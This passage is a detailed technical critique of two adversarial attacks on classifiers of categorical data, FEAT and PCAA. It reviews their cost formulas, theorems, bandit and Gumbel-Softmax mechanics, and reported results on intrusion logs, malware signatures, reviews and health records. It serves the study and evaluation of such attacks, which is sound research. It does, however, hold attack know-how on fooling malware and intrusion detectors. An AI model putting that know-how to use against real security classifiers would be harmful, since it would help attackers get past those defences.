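In short searches, however, the count bonus can make FEAT choose features almost entirely by their first-trial rewards. Suppose L = 10. After the first trials, all ten features have the same count bonus and no variance, so FEAT changes the one with the highest reward. That feature now has two trials and a count bonus of log 11 ÷ 2 = 1.20, while the other nine have 2.40. Rewards stay below 1 until the attack succeeds, so a higher mean alone cannot offset the smaller count bonus, and the variance bonus adds little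 unless the feature's two rewards were far apart. FEAT therefore changes the feature with the second-highest first reward next, then the third, and would normally return to a feature only after changing all ten. But it starts a new pass after τ rounds, and Bao and colleagues report values of τ of six or lower, so in this example FEAT changes only the τ features with the highest first-trial rewards.

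This assumes that t includes the first trials, as in UCB-V. The pseudocode seems to restart the count in each pass, but then the first round would require the logarithm of zero.

### The stated costs

Bao and colleagues give formulas for comparing the number of queries that five attacks need. FSGS and OMPGS are the greedy searches of Wang and colleagues, and GradAttack is the attack of Lei and colleagues. The two example columns apply the formulas with L = 10, M set to the number of alternative values (1,102 for a log, 1 for a malware signature), and τ set to a third of the budget, rounded to 2 and 5.

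| Attack | Stated number of queries | Intrusion report, 5 changes | Malware report, 14 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | Σ (N − t) × M × 2ᵗ | 575,000 | 82 million |
| GradAttack | T × Σ C(L, k) × Mᵏ | 2.7 × 10³⁰ per iteration | 1,024 per iteration |
| OMPGS | Σ L × 2ᵗ | 310 | 163,830 |
| FEAT-B | L × M + T | 11,025 | 24 |
| FEAT | (L × M + τ) × T | 33,066 | 45 |

T means different things in different rows. It is the number of changes for FSGS and OMPGS, the number of bandit rounds for FEAT-B, and the number of passes for FEAT, where each pass can make τ changes. The printed sums for the greedy searches run from t = 0 to T, which is one round too many, so the examples stop at T − 1.

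The work FEAT does grows linearly because every pass takes the same amount. It tries M values for each of L features, then makes one query in each of the τ rounds. The greedy searches double their work each round to test subsets of their earlier changes. FEAT keeps all its earlier changes, so it can't drop one that has become useless.

The number of queries also grows linearly for a simple greedy search that keeps every change, so the bandit itself isn't the reason for the linear growth. If that search tried only L shortlisted features, it would need L × M queries per change, whereas FEAT uses L × M queries once for every τ changes. FEAT therefore needs about τ times fewer queries because it relies on measurements that may be out of date.

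By these formulas, FEAT takes far less computation than OMPGS on the malware report but a hundred times as much on the intrusion report. OMPGS shortlists specific replacements, so its formula does not include M, whereas FEAT shortlists features and then has to find values for them. On the intrusion report, FEAT takes less computation than OMPGS only for 12 or more changes. The table leaves out gradient computations, where FEAT has a clear advantage. It needs 3 to make five changes to the intrusion report, while OMPGS needs 31.

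The formulas can't exactly describe the attacks that Bao and colleagues ran. FEAT used 111 queries per intrusion report on average, but trying every value of even one log would take 1,102. Perhaps the program uses the gradient to pick the value as well as the feature, in which case M would drop out of the formula. The formula for GradAttack is even less accurate, since no experiment could make 10³⁰ queries. It assumes that the attack tries every value of every shortlisted feature in every combination. If each shortlisted feature had only one replacement value, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

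### Theorem 1: gradients and the effect of a change

Bao and colleagues justify the gradient ranking with a theorem that limits how much a set of changes can move a class's score. Let g be the part of the gradient that belongs to the altered indicators, ‖g‖ its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ζ the largest number of features in which the inputs may differ. As in the analysis of greedy search, c_min and c_max describe the least and greatest curvature of the score. The theorem states that

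|change in score| ≤ the larger of ‖g‖² ÷ (2·c_min) and ‖g‖ + c_max × ζ ÷ 2.

If the score were linear, the gradient would give the exact effect of a change. Curvature introduces an error in this estimate, but the error is bounded if the curvature is bounded.

The theorem's printed limit is too low, even for a single swap. Suppose a swap turns off an indicator with a slope of −0.1 and turns on one with a slope of +0.1, and the score has an upward curvature of 0.1 in every direction. Each indicator adds 0.1 from its slope and 0.05 from the curvature, so the score rises by 0.30, but the theorem's limit is 0.19. The proof combines the two slopes into a length of 0.14 instead of adding their absolute values to get 0.20, and it includes the curvature term only once although two indicators change. Adding the absolute slopes and c_max ÷ 2 for every altered indicator gives a valid limit, which is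 exactly 0.30 here.

Even a corrected theorem would not show that the features with the largest gradients are the best ones to change, because it only gives an upper bound on the effect. If c_max = 0.4, the bound for a swap is the sum of its slopes plus 0.4 for curvature. A swap whose slopes add up to 0.1 could then move the score by up to 0.5, and one whose slopes add up to 0.3 could move it by up to 0.7, but the first could still have the larger effect.

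The better support for the ranking is empirical. On the health records, the seven features that the gradient step selected most often were all among the 20 most sensitive of 4,130 diagnosis codes, where sensitivity is the average effect of changing one feature alone. On the intrusion data, Bao and colleagues report that the five most selected features were also all in the top 20. This is informative only if they ranked the 1,103 actions rather than the logs, because a report has just 20 logs.

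### Theorem 2: the regret bound

The second theorem limits FEAT's expected regret after T trials:

expected regret ≤ sum over the L features of [ 8(δ_l² ÷ Δ_l + 2) log T + α ÷ (α − 2) × Δ_l ],

where δ_l² is the variance of feature l's rewards and Δ_l is the gap between its average reward and that of the best shortlisted feature.

The proof follows the usual argument for UCB rules. FEAT chooses a worse feature only while that feature's bonus can cover the gap. After about 8(δ_l² ÷ Δ_l² + 2 ÷ Δ_l) log T trials, the bonus should be too small to do so. From then on, FEAT picks the feature only if the record of that feature or of the best one is wrong by more than its bonus. According to the proof, when α is above 2, the chance of such an error falls quickly enough with t to keep the expected number of these mistakes finite. Multiplying the expected number of trials by Δ_l gives the feature's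 share of the regret.

Bao and colleagues tested FEAT with α = 0, 2, 4 and 8, but the theorem covers only 4 and 8. At α = 2 the bound divides by zero, and below 2 the argument fails. The attack may still do well at 0 and 2. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) finds that UCB rules with too little exploration do well on simple problems, but that on others their regret grows as a power of the number of trials instead of its logarithm.

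Another step of the proof requires α to be at most 2. After the stated number of trials, the variance bonus can still be as large as Δ_l × √(α ÷ 8), but it must be no more than half of Δ_l for the argument to hold. For any α above 2, this fails if the variance is large enough compared with the gap. Multiplying the variance term of the bound by α ÷ 2 would repair the step. In the corresponding theorem of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, α multiplies the logarithm, so more exploration leads to more regret. In FEAT's bound, α appears only in a fraction that falls as α rises, which would mean that more exploration is always better.

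FEAT's count bonus is also smaller than the theory behind it requires. Audibert and colleagues prove their guarantee for a count bonus of more than 3b × log t ÷ trials, where b is the width of the range of rewards. For rewards between 0 and 2, that is over six times FEAT's bonus. They also prove that regret can grow as a power of T if the factor multiplying log t ÷ trials is below b ÷ 2. Here b ÷ 2 is 1, which is exactly FEAT's factor. With α = 2, FEAT's score is the one they derive by setting every constant to its critical value, and they call smaller constants "unwise".

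Even if the bound were correct, it would be too loose to be informative for searches this short. At T = 6, the constant part alone is 16 × log 6, or about 29 for each feature, but the total loss over six trials with rewards between 0 and 2 can't exceed 12. Audibert and colleagues note that their own bound, which has similar constants, only becomes informative after about 91 trials.

Bao and colleagues argue that the gradient ranking lowers the bound, because it leaves only sensitive features, with small gaps between them. But the bound also divides by the gap, Δ_l, since similar features take more trials to tell apart. With a variance of 0.01, α = 4 and T = 6, narrowing a gap from 0.20 to 0.05 raises the gap-dependent part of the bound from 1.1 to 3.0. The bound doesn't reflect that confusing two nearly equal features causes little regret.

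### Rewards that drift

A slot machine's average payout does not depend on earlier plays. FEAT, however, changes the input in every round, so the effect of changing log 7 can depend on whether the attack has already changed log 12. Since a trained classifier normally returns the same scores for the same input, a feature's rewards vary because the rest of the input has changed, not because of the random noise that UCB-V's bonuses allow for.

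The rewards would drift even if the features did not interact, because a reward depends on the total margin after a change, not on how much that change added. Suppose the margin starts at −0.30 and changing each of five features adds 0.06 to it, regardless of the others. Testing the fifth feature on the original input gives a reward of 0.76. Testing it after one, two, three and four other changes gives 0.82, 0.88, 0.94 and 1.00, although the feature always contributes 0.06.

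Bao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give two answers. First, FEAT restarts often, so the rewards only have to stay roughly stable for τ rounds. Second, they tracked the rewards of the ten most sensitive features over about six consecutive rounds and report that the standard deviation was less than 1% of the mean on all four of their data sets. They concede that they have no proof that the bandit rule works under these conditions.

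It isn't clear how stable the rewards were, because the text describes the standard deviation divided by the mean, while the formula beside it has the variance divided by the mean. In the example with five features, the mean reward is 0.88, the standard deviation 0.085 and the variance 0.0072. The standard deviation is 9.6% of the mean, which would fail the test, but the variance is 0.8% of the mean, which would pass even though the attack has gone from a correct prediction to the threshold of a wrong one.

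If the standard deviation was as small as reported in the text, the other changes hardly affected the rewards. That is plausible when one feature almost entirely determines the outcome. But when an attack needs several changes, each has to raise the margin, which also raises the rewards.

In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) study bandits whose rewards change abruptly at unknown times. They show that ordinary UCB rules can keep choosing the old best arm after another arm becomes better. If a rule has logarithmic regret under fixed rewards, its regret over T plays with such changes can be at least of order T / log T, which is nearly as bad as losing a fixed amount on every play. They recommend giving old rewards less weight or averaging only the most recent ones.

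Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, analyse restarts, the remedy FEAT uses. If the total change in the average rewards stays within a known limit, a UCB rule that resets at suitable intervals achieves the best possible order of worst-case regret. Bao and colleagues don't cite this result, and it wouldn't transfer directly, because it assumes that rewards change over time regardless of the gambler's choices, whereas in FEAT the attacker's own choices cause the changes.

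The parameter τ determines how often FEAT restarts. Bao and colleagues set it to a third of the budget in the main text, but report in the appendix that 5 and 6 worked best. These values agree for the malware reports, where the budget is 14, but not for the other three data sets in the main experiments, where the budget is 5 or 6 and a third of it is about 2. With τ = 2, the attack restarts after every second change, so the bandit learns almost nothing before it loses its records. With τ = 5 or 6, the attack can spend the whole budget in the first pass and never restart, which removes the main protection against drift.

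### Low regret without a misclassification

Regret compares FEAT with an attacker who always picks the best single feature on the shortlist. That attacker may fail too, so low regret doesn't guarantee a successful attack, although Bao and colleagues write that a smaller regret "guarantees in theory a more successful attack". In the earlier example, either log 7 or log 12 is enough to make a report urgent. If the other logs don't matter, no single change moves the margin. All the features then have the same reward, so every choice has zero regret, including choices that never lead to changing both logs.

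The shortlist can hide a failure in the same way. Regret compares only the L features on the list, so it does not increase if the gradient ranking misses the most useful feature. For example, a shortlist of ten equally useless features would give a regret of zero.

Regret also adds up the losses from every trial, while an attacker needs only one input that the classifier gets wrong. Bandit researchers treat the search for one good final choice as a separate problem, called pure exploration. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that the two goals conflict. For a UCB rule that ends by recommending the arm it has played most, more exploration raises the bound on total regret but lowers the expected loss from the final recommendation. An attacker whose query limit allows some wasted queries should therefore explore more than a low-regret rule would.

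## FEAT on reviews, intrusion logs, malware reports and health records

Bao and colleagues compared FEAT with six other attacks on four data sets. FEAT had the highest success rate on intrusion logs and malware reports, and tied for highest on Yelp reviews and health records. It was also the fastest, or tied for fastest, on all four. However, a time limit probably held back its main rival, and some of the query counts don't fit the published algorithm.

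### The classifiers and the attacks

The Yelp classifier uses a review's text to predict its rating, from one to five stars. Bao and colleagues trained it on 650,000 reviews and kept 50,000 for the attacks. For each of the other data sets, they trained on a random 80% and attacked the rest.

The intrusion classifier sorts reports into three threat levels, using data from a cyber-security vendor. The malware classifier detects malicious programs from 5,000 yes-or-no signatures that experts selected. Its data cover 20,000 harmless programs and 10,972 malicious ones. The health classifier predicts heart failure from the diagnosis codes of a patient's 4 to 200 past visits. The malware classifier is a small convolutional network, and the other three are LSTMs.

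The Yelp classifier is right on 61% of unaltered inputs, compared with 92% for the intrusion report classifier, 93% for health records and 94% for malware reports.

Four of the six attacks compared with FEAT ran on all the data sets: the greedy searches FSGS and OMPGS, GradAttack (from Lei and colleagues) and FEAT-B, which picks its shortlist at random. The other two work only on text. TextFooler replaces words with others that have similar embeddings, and TextBugger makes changes that look like typing errors. Every attack had up to 1,000 seconds per input.

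Each cell of the table gives the success rate, the average number of queries and the average runtime.

| Attack | Yelp reviews, budget 6 | Intrusion reports, budget 5 | Malware reports, budget 14 | Health records, budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT | 97%, 887, 0.14 s | 92%, 111, 0.28 s | 91%, 5,923, 2.89 s | 94%, 20, 0.35 s |
| FEAT-B | 90%, 2,057, 0.14 s | 74%, 2,500, 19.5 s | 87%, 9,959, 3.65 s | 94%, 7,108, 167 s |
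| FSGS | 97%, 24,000, 0.52 s | 80%, 37,000, 136 s | 88%, 213,256, 435 s | 84%, 58,000, 482 s |
| OMPGS | 96%, 7,000, 1.25 s | 77%, 127, 1.99 s | 80%, 27,758, 360 s | 94%, 35, 27.5 s |
| GradAttack | 78%, 10,000, 0.15 s | 59%, 2,100, 21.2 s | 67%, 18,563, 3.51 s | 94%, 204, 2.34 s |
| TextFooler | 88%, 167, 0.42 s | – | – | – |
| TextBugger | 64%, 23, 1.18 s | – | – | – |

FEAT's clearest advantage was on the intrusion reports, where its success rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of FSGS and it used a tiny fraction of the queries. On malware, it beat FSGS by only three points but used 36 times fewer queries. On health records, it succeeded no more often than FEAT-B, OMPGS and GradAttack, so its only advantage there was efficiency.

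The comparison with the text attacks is uneven because TextFooler and TextBugger make only changes that should leave a review readable, while FEAT has no such restriction. Its 97% success rate therefore doesn't make it a better attack on text. Bao and colleagues say they included these attacks only to show that a general method can also work on text.

In their introduction, Bao and colleagues claim that FEAT needs between a tenth and a third of the computation of earlier attacks. The runtimes roughly match this claim for the two text attacks. For the other attacks, FEAT's runtime ranges from less than a thousandth of theirs (FSGS on health records) to 93% (GradAttack on reviews). They also claim that FEAT changes fewer features, but the main results don't include the number of changes.

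### What counts as a success

Bao and colleagues calculate the success rate over all test inputs but don't say whether an input that the classifier already got wrong counts as a success. This matters most for the Yelp reviews, since the classifier gets 39% of them wrong without an attack. If those errors count as successes, FEAT fooled the classifier on 95% of the reviews that the classifier had rated correctly, and TextBugger on 41%. An attack only has to cause a wrong rating, so moving a review from four stars to five is enough.

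On the malware data, about 65% of the tested programs should be harmless if the test set has the same mix as the full collection. An attack on a harmless program succeeds by making it look malicious, which doesn't help someone trying to get malware past a scanner. FEAT failed on 9% of all tested programs, so its success rate on malicious programs could be anywhere from about 75%, if every failure was on malware, to 100%, if none was.

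### Where one feature dominates

Bao and colleagues measured the sensitivity of each feature to explain the differences between data sets. Sensitivity is the average change in the classifier's confidence when only that feature changes. On the intrusion reports, feature 19 has a sensitivity above 0.5, and no other feature reaches 0.2. If the numbering starts at 0, feature 19 is the last log the LSTM processes before it classifies the input. On the health records, one feature has a sensitivity of 0.24 and most of the others are below 0.04. The malware signatures all have similar sensitivities, between 0.435 and 0.502.

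A gradient ranking is most useful when a few features matter far more than the rest. On the intrusion reports, choosing the shortlist at random lowered the success rate from 92% to 74%, because a random list can miss the important log. On malware, where almost any signature works about as well as any other, it lowered the rate only from 91% to 87%.

On health records, FEAT-B succeeded as often as FEAT but needed 7,108 queries instead of 20. Only a few features in these records are highly sensitive, so a short random list of changes would usually miss them. FEAT-B probably used long lists, and a list of thousands of changes is likely to include a useful one by chance. Bao and colleagues don't report how long the lists were, so the two methods may differ in how many changes they considered as well as in how they chose them.

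The malware signatures may be about equally important, but the reported sensitivities are too high to be average effects of single changes. With two classes, moving 0.435 of confidence from one to the other shifts the margin by 0.87. The margin can't start below −1, so two such changes should be enough for the attack to succeed on most programs. But when Bao and colleagues allowed ten changes, FEAT still failed on a quarter of the programs.

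Sensitivity also doesn't explain why FEAT beat FSGS on the intrusion reports. FSGS tests all 22,040 single changes in its first round, so it finds any single change that fools the classifier. FEAT can do better only on reports that need several changes or where FSGS runs out of time.

### How the time limit affected FSGS

FSGS averaged 37,000 queries and 136 seconds per intrusion report, or about 270 queries per second. At that speed, it could make 270,000 queries within the 1,000-second limit. Its first three rounds take 154,000 queries and its fourth takes another 176,000, so it would run out of time in the fourth round and never make the fifth change the budget allows.

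With a budget of six, Bao and colleagues report 70,000 queries in 56 seconds, more than four times as fast. At that speed, FSGS could finish five rounds in about 550 seconds, but not the sixth. Its success rate rose from 80% to 85%, which the higher speed could explain better than the larger budget. FEAT reached 94% at the same budget, still nine points ahead of the faster FSGS.

These estimates assume that the query and runtime averages cover the same attacks, which may not be true. Bao and colleagues average the number of queries over successful attacks, but they describe runtime as the average time to attack one input. Leaving out failures also makes an attack look more efficient if it fails on the inputs that need the most work.

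The time limit seems to have had an even stronger effect on the health records. FSGS made about 120 queries per second on them, and its first round takes 4,130 queries for each visit, one for every possible diagnosis code. It could therefore finish that round in 1,000 seconds only for patients with fewer than about 30 visits. Its success rate of 84% may be due more to slow computation than to poor choices. Slow computation is still a disadvantage for an attacker with limited time, but it doesn't show that a bandit finds better combinations of changes than a greedy search.

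FEAT-B, which runs the bandit search without gradients, succeeded less often than FSGS on the intrusion reports (74% versus 80%), so FEAT's advantage on this data seems to depend on its gradient ranking.

### What FEAT counts as a query

The published version of FEAT would need at least 1,102 queries per intrusion report, but its reported average is 111. Bao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

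The program might evaluate all the replacements for a log in one batch and count the batch as a single query. But if FSGS counted queries this way, it would need only 20 in its first round, and its average of 37,000 would make no sense. The counts for the two attacks would then measure different things and could not be meaningfully compared.

FEAT more likely uses the gradient to pick particular replacements, as OMPGS does. With a budget of five and τ = 2, FEAT makes at most three passes, so an average of 111 queries requires at least 35 candidates in each pass. A report has only 20 logs, so the shortlist must contain several replacements for some of them. Using the gradient this way would also explain why FEAT and OMPGS have similar query counts (111 and 127), and it would mean that FEAT never tests most of the possible replacements.

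The same reasoning suggests that FEAT's shortlist was long on the malware reports. FEAT makes three or four passes there, depending on how τ is rounded, so 5,923 queries imply that the gradient ranking left roughly 1,500 to 2,000 of the 5,000 signatures to test in each pass.

In its first round, FSGS tries every permitted replacement for every word. For a 100-word Yelp review, 24,000 queries allow at most 240 replacements per word, far fewer than the words in an ordinary vocabulary. Bao and colleagues don't say how they limited the replacements. If they used a list of similar words, the Yelp part of the experiment was not fully domain-agnostic.

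### When queries and runtime disagree

An attack that makes fewer queries can still take longer to run. On the Yelp reviews, TextBugger made the fewest queries (23) but took more than twice as long as FSGS, which made 24,000. A graphics processor can evaluate thousands of similar inputs together, but an attack that bases each change on the result of the last one has to wait for each result. An attacker who pays an online service for each query would prefer TextBugger on cost, while a company testing its own classifier would care more about runtime.

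Gradient computations also take time but don't count as queries. On malware, OMPGS made about five times as many queries as FEAT but took 125 times as long. OMPGS can need 16,383 gradients over fourteen rounds.

Gradient computations don't fully explain why OMPGS was slower than FEAT on health records, where OMPGS took 27.5 seconds for 35 queries and FEAT took 0.35 seconds for 20. OMPGS makes at least one query for every gradient, so it computed at most 35 gradients on average. FEAT computes at least one gradient in its 0.35 seconds, so at that speed 35 gradients and 35 queries would take at most about 12 seconds. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as slower code or failed attacks that count towards the runtime but not the queries.

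### Tests of the exploration constant

Bao and colleagues also varied α, the constant that multiplies the variance bonus in FEAT's score. The table gives success rates and average queries.

| α | Yelp reviews, budget 6 | Intrusion reports, budget 5 | Malware reports, budget 12 | Health records, budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89%, 1,293 | 81%, 352 | 82%, 23,839 | 84%, 30 |
| 2 | 95%, 662 | 92%, 113 | 87%, 6,607 | 90%, 25 |
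| 4 | 96%, 643 | 92%, 111 | 87%, 6,607 | 90%, 25 |
| 8 | 95%, 632 | 93%, 119 | 87%, 6,607 | 94%, 20 |

On malware, α = 2, 4 and 8 give identical results, including at a budget of ten, where all three reach 75% with 7,080 queries. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the nearly equal signatures, which leave little to gain from exploration. A simpler reason, suggested by FEAT's scoring rule, is that with a long shortlist FEAT normally starts a new pass before it tries any feature twice, so α multiplies a variance of zero and has no effect.

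By that reasoning, α = 0 should also give the same result, but with that setting FEAT needed 3.6 times as many queries and succeeded less often. One line of the appendix proof has α in both bonuses, not just the variance bonus. If the program uses that version, setting α to 0 removes both bonuses, and FEAT keeps returning to the feature with the highest average reward. Changing a yes-or-no signature a second time only restores its original value, so many of those queries would be wasted. The experiment would then show that FEAT needs some bonus for less-tried features, but would give little evidence of how large that bonus should be.

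Bao and colleagues recommend a large α when a few features dominate and a small one when all features are similar. Only the results on health records clearly support this advice. On the intrusion reports, which have the most dominant feature, α = 2, 4 and 8 gave success rates within a point of one another.

The choice of α also affects the main comparison. FEAT's main result on health records matches the run with α = 8, while its result on intrusion reports matches the run with α = 4. Bao and colleagues seem to have chosen a separate α for each data set after seeing how well it worked on the inputs they were attacking. With α = 2 or 4, FEAT would have succeeded on 90% of health records, behind the three attacks it tied with. On the Yelp reviews, the main result of 887 queries doesn't match any run in the α test at the same budget.

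### How much the results vary by chance

Some of the reported differences are too small to rank the attacks. When the Yelp budget rose from six changes to eight, the success rate of FSGS fell from 97% to 95%. The larger budget can't have caused the drop, because FSGS would make the same first six changes and stop as soon as it succeeded. The time limit can't explain it either, since the average attack took 1.62 seconds. TextFooler's success rate also fell, from 88% to 86%.

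Bao and colleagues may have attacked different reviews in the two experiments, or they may have left the classifier's dropout on during the attacks, which would make its scores vary randomly. They give no margins of error. They describe the whole held-out part of each data set as test data, but they may have used a smaller sample, because running FSGS on all 6,194 held-out malware reports at 435 seconds each would take about 31 days of computing.

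If a success rate can change by two points for no clear reason, FEAT's three-point lead over FSGS on malware is only weak evidence that FEAT finds more successful attacks. Its 12-point lead on the intrusion reports is much too large to be explained by such variation, although the time limit may account for part of it.

Runtimes vary even more. In the malware tests with a budget of ten, the runs with α = 2, 4 and 8 made the same number of queries but took 2.39, 4.10 and 3.51 seconds. In the main comparison, FEAT took 2.89 seconds, GradAttack 3.51 and FEAT-B 3.65, so FEAT is not clearly faster than the other two. The two greedy searches took at least 360 seconds, and their difference from FEAT is far larger than this variation.

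### How far the results support domain-agnostic use

FEAT used the same search on words, logs, software signatures and diagnosis codes, and succeeded on at least 91% of inputs from each data set. This is good evidence that the search itself can work across applications. FEAT still relied on some knowledge of each application, since experts had selected the malware signatures and the best α differed between data sets.

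Bao and colleagues did not check whether the changed inputs were possible. Replacing a log could produce a sequence of actions that no intruder could carry out, and a deleted signature might represent something the malware must do to work. Requiring possible inputs can only reduce an attacker's options, so the best possible attack under that requirement can't succeed more often than the best one without it. The experiments don't show how much lower FEAT's success rate would be under that requirement.

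FEAT always replaces a category with another real category, so it avoids one basic kind of invalid input. Attacks designed for continuous data often produce values that match no category. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), unconstrained attacks produced entries as large as 247,739 for a feature called "State", where a valid record has a 1 for one value and zeros for the rest. Versions with constraints kept the records valid and took little extra time.

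All results for FEAT come from its developers, and there appears to be no independent re-test from 2025 or 2026. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, found that most of the attacks it covered hardly change categorical features. Except for projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient, the attacks mainly changed numerical features, even on a data set where 99 of the 105 features were categorical.

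## PCAA: searching over probabilities instead of categories

Greedy attacks and FEAT always swap one category for another in a real input. The Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack (PCAA) instead gives every possible value of every feature a probability, adjusts all the probabilities together, and turns them into real inputs only at the end. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so the attacker can follow a gradient, as in an attack on an image. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes PCAA to get an attack nearly as strong as a slow search but fast enough to run repeatedly while training a classifier to resist it.

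### A distribution for each feature

For the intrusion report, PCAA keeps a table with a row for each of the 20 logs and a column for each of the 1,103 actions. The entry π(i, j) is the probability that log i takes action j. To draw a report, the attacker picks each log's action independently, using the probabilities in its row. If log 7 keeps its current action with probability 0.9 and takes one particular other action with probability 0.1, about one in ten of the drawn reports contains that swap.

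The attacker wants a table whose reports tend to fool the classifier and rarely exceed the budget:

maximise the average of L(f(x′), y) over inputs x′ drawn from π, where x′ has more than ε changes with probability at most δ.

L is the loss, which rises as the classifier's score for the correct class y falls.

Without a budget, the highest possible average loss over random inputs equals the loss of the best single input. If every row except log 7's stays fixed, the average loss is a weighted average over log 7's possible actions, and the weights are the probabilities in its row. Moving all of that row's probability to the action with the highest loss therefore cannot lower the average loss. Doing the same for each row in turn produces a single report whose loss is at least the original average.

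### A penalty that limits changes only loosely

He and colleagues replace the condition on the budget with a penalty that is easy to differentiate. For each feature, they take the cross-entropy between its distribution and its current value x_i, which here is −log π(i, x_i). PCAA then maximises

average loss − λ × max(0, Σ −log π(i, x_i) − ζ),

where the sum runs over all features, ζ is the total cross-entropy allowed without a penalty, and λ sets the weight of any excess.

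A feature that keeps its value with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that keeps it with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The amount a feature adds is always at least its probability of changing, so if the sum is at most ζ, at most ζ features change on average.

Limiting this sum doesn't limit the probability of exceeding the budget, although He and colleagues say that it does so "equivalently". Because the features are independent, the sum is minus the logarithm of the probability that nothing changes. Suppose the budget and the sum are both 5, so that 0.7% of the drawn reports are identical to the original. If a single log accounts for the whole sum, it changes 99.3% of the time, and no drawn report exceeds the budget. If all 20 logs instead change with probability 22% each, 27% of the drawn reports have more than five changes.

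The same sum is also too small for five reliable changes. If five features contribute equally to it, each changes with probability 63%, and all five change in only 10% of draws. For each to change 99% of the time, the sum would have to be 23. An attacker could avoid this mismatch by penalising the average number of changes, which is the sum of 1 − π(i, x_i), or by calculating the exact probability of exceeding the budget.

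### Gumbel-Softmax, step by step

Calculating the average loss exactly would mean testing 1,103²⁰, or about 7 × 10⁶⁰, reports, so PCAA estimates the gradient of that loss from random draws. But an ordinary draw has no useful gradient, because if an action's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the drawn action usually stays the same and occasionally changes to a different one.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) replaces the jump with a smooth change. Suppose a feature can take the values A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

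1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each value, and convert it into "Gumbel noise", g = −log(−log u). If the three numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37.
2. Add the noise to the logarithm of each probability. This gives −0.54 for A, −0.11 for B and −1.94 for C.
3. For an ordinary draw, pick the value with the largest total, which is B here. Over many draws, this rule picks A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%.
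4. For a smooth draw, divide the totals by a temperature τ, take the exponential of each, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

The last step gives each value a share instead of picking one.

| Temperature | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

With the noise held fixed, a small rise in A's probability slightly raises A's share. The attacker can therefore compute how the loss changes with the shares, and how the shares change with the probabilities. During this step the classifier processes a mixture of categories. At a temperature of 1, for example, a network that uses embeddings would get 0.36 times A's embedding plus 0.55 times B's plus 0.09 times C's.

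Lowering the temperature brings the mixture closer to a real category, but it also makes the gradients vary more from draw to draw. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it gradually.

In each iteration, PCAA averages the gradient over several sets of noise and moves the table a step in that direction. To save time, it doesn't rescale the rows to add up to 1, so each entry is a positive weight with an upper limit C. The softmax gives the same output for weights of 7, 2 and 1 as for probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The penalty still has to use rescaled values, because otherwise the attacker could avoid it by making all the weights larger. The printed algorithm mistakenly enforces the upper limit by taking the larger of each weight and C, which would raise every weight to at least C. It should take the smaller.

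After the last iteration, the attacker draws real categories from the table. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the attacker draws 100 inputs, discards any that exceed the budget, and succeeds if at least one of the rest fools the classifier. They also plot the final distributions of four features of the intrusion data at three budgets. One value dominates each distribution, whether or not PCAA changes the feature, so most draws are probably alike.

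### What each attack costs

He and colleagues compare PCAA with four searches that first choose ε features and then search for values for them. The full search tries every value of each feature separately, keeps the ε features with the largest effects, and tests every combination of their values. It can still miss the best attack because it fixes the set of features before testing combinations. The one-pass greedy attack chooses features in the same way but fills them one at a time, keeping the best value for each. The other two attacks choose features with a single gradient computation, an approach taken from Lei and colleagues. Unlike FSGS, the stepwise greedy search, none of the four ranks the features again after a change.

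The table gives the stated complexity per input, where N is the number of features and M is the number of values. The paper calls these n and d.

| Attack | Stated cost | Intrusion report, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | NM + M^ε | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| One-pass greedy | NM + εM | 27,575 |
| PCAA | constant × NM | constant × 22,060 |

Only the full search's running time grows exponentially with the budget. He et al. write that earlier methods "usually search in a greedy way, which has exponential time complexity", but the one-pass attack needs just M more evaluations for each extra change. Their own timings confirm this. Raising the budget from one to five on the intrusion data made the one-pass attack 22% slower, close to the 19% expected from the formula.

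PCAA's formula doesn't show an advantage over the one-pass attack either. Its constant is the number of noise draws times the number of iterations, which can easily be in the hundreds. The two formulas also use different units, since NM counts classifier evaluations for the greedy attack but table entries for PCAA. In a later appendix, He and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the network as one unit, which removes NM from PCAA's formula. With 10 draws and 100 iterations, PCAA would need 2,000 passes, against 27,575 for the one-pass attack. This comparison is fairer, but it treats the constant as fixed, and a larger table may need more draws or iterations. PCAA's advantage over the one-pass attack therefore has to come from its success rate or its measured running time.

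### Success rates and running times

In the experiments, an LSTM sorted intrusion reports into three classes. A character-level convolutional network sorted news articles by topic, and the attacks could choose from 70 replacement characters. Another LSTM sorted gene fragments, which have 60 positions with five possible values each, into three classes. The table gives the success rates and average running times in seconds from the 2022 version of the paper.

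| Attack | Intrusion, 2 changes | Intrusion, 5 changes | News, 2 changes | News, 5 changes | Genes, 2 changes | Genes, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 81.2%, 2,028 | over 10 hours | 67.4%, 21.9 | over 10 hours | 75.8%, 1.02 | 90.9%, 8.25 |
| One-pass greedy | 71.3%, 38.1 | 91.1%, 43.2 | 60.7%, 15.4 | 86.7%, 15.9 | 74.4%, 0.91 | 83.7%, 0.93 |
| Gradient, full search | 75.4%, 1,022 | over 10 hours | 59.2%, 3.24 | over 10 hours | 68.3%, 0.08 | 82.5%, 3.56 |
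| Gradient, one-pass | 63.7%, 2.01 | 82.4%, 4.56 | 41.3%, 0.39 | 72.3%, 0.86 | 65.3%, 0.03 | 80.5%, 0.04 |
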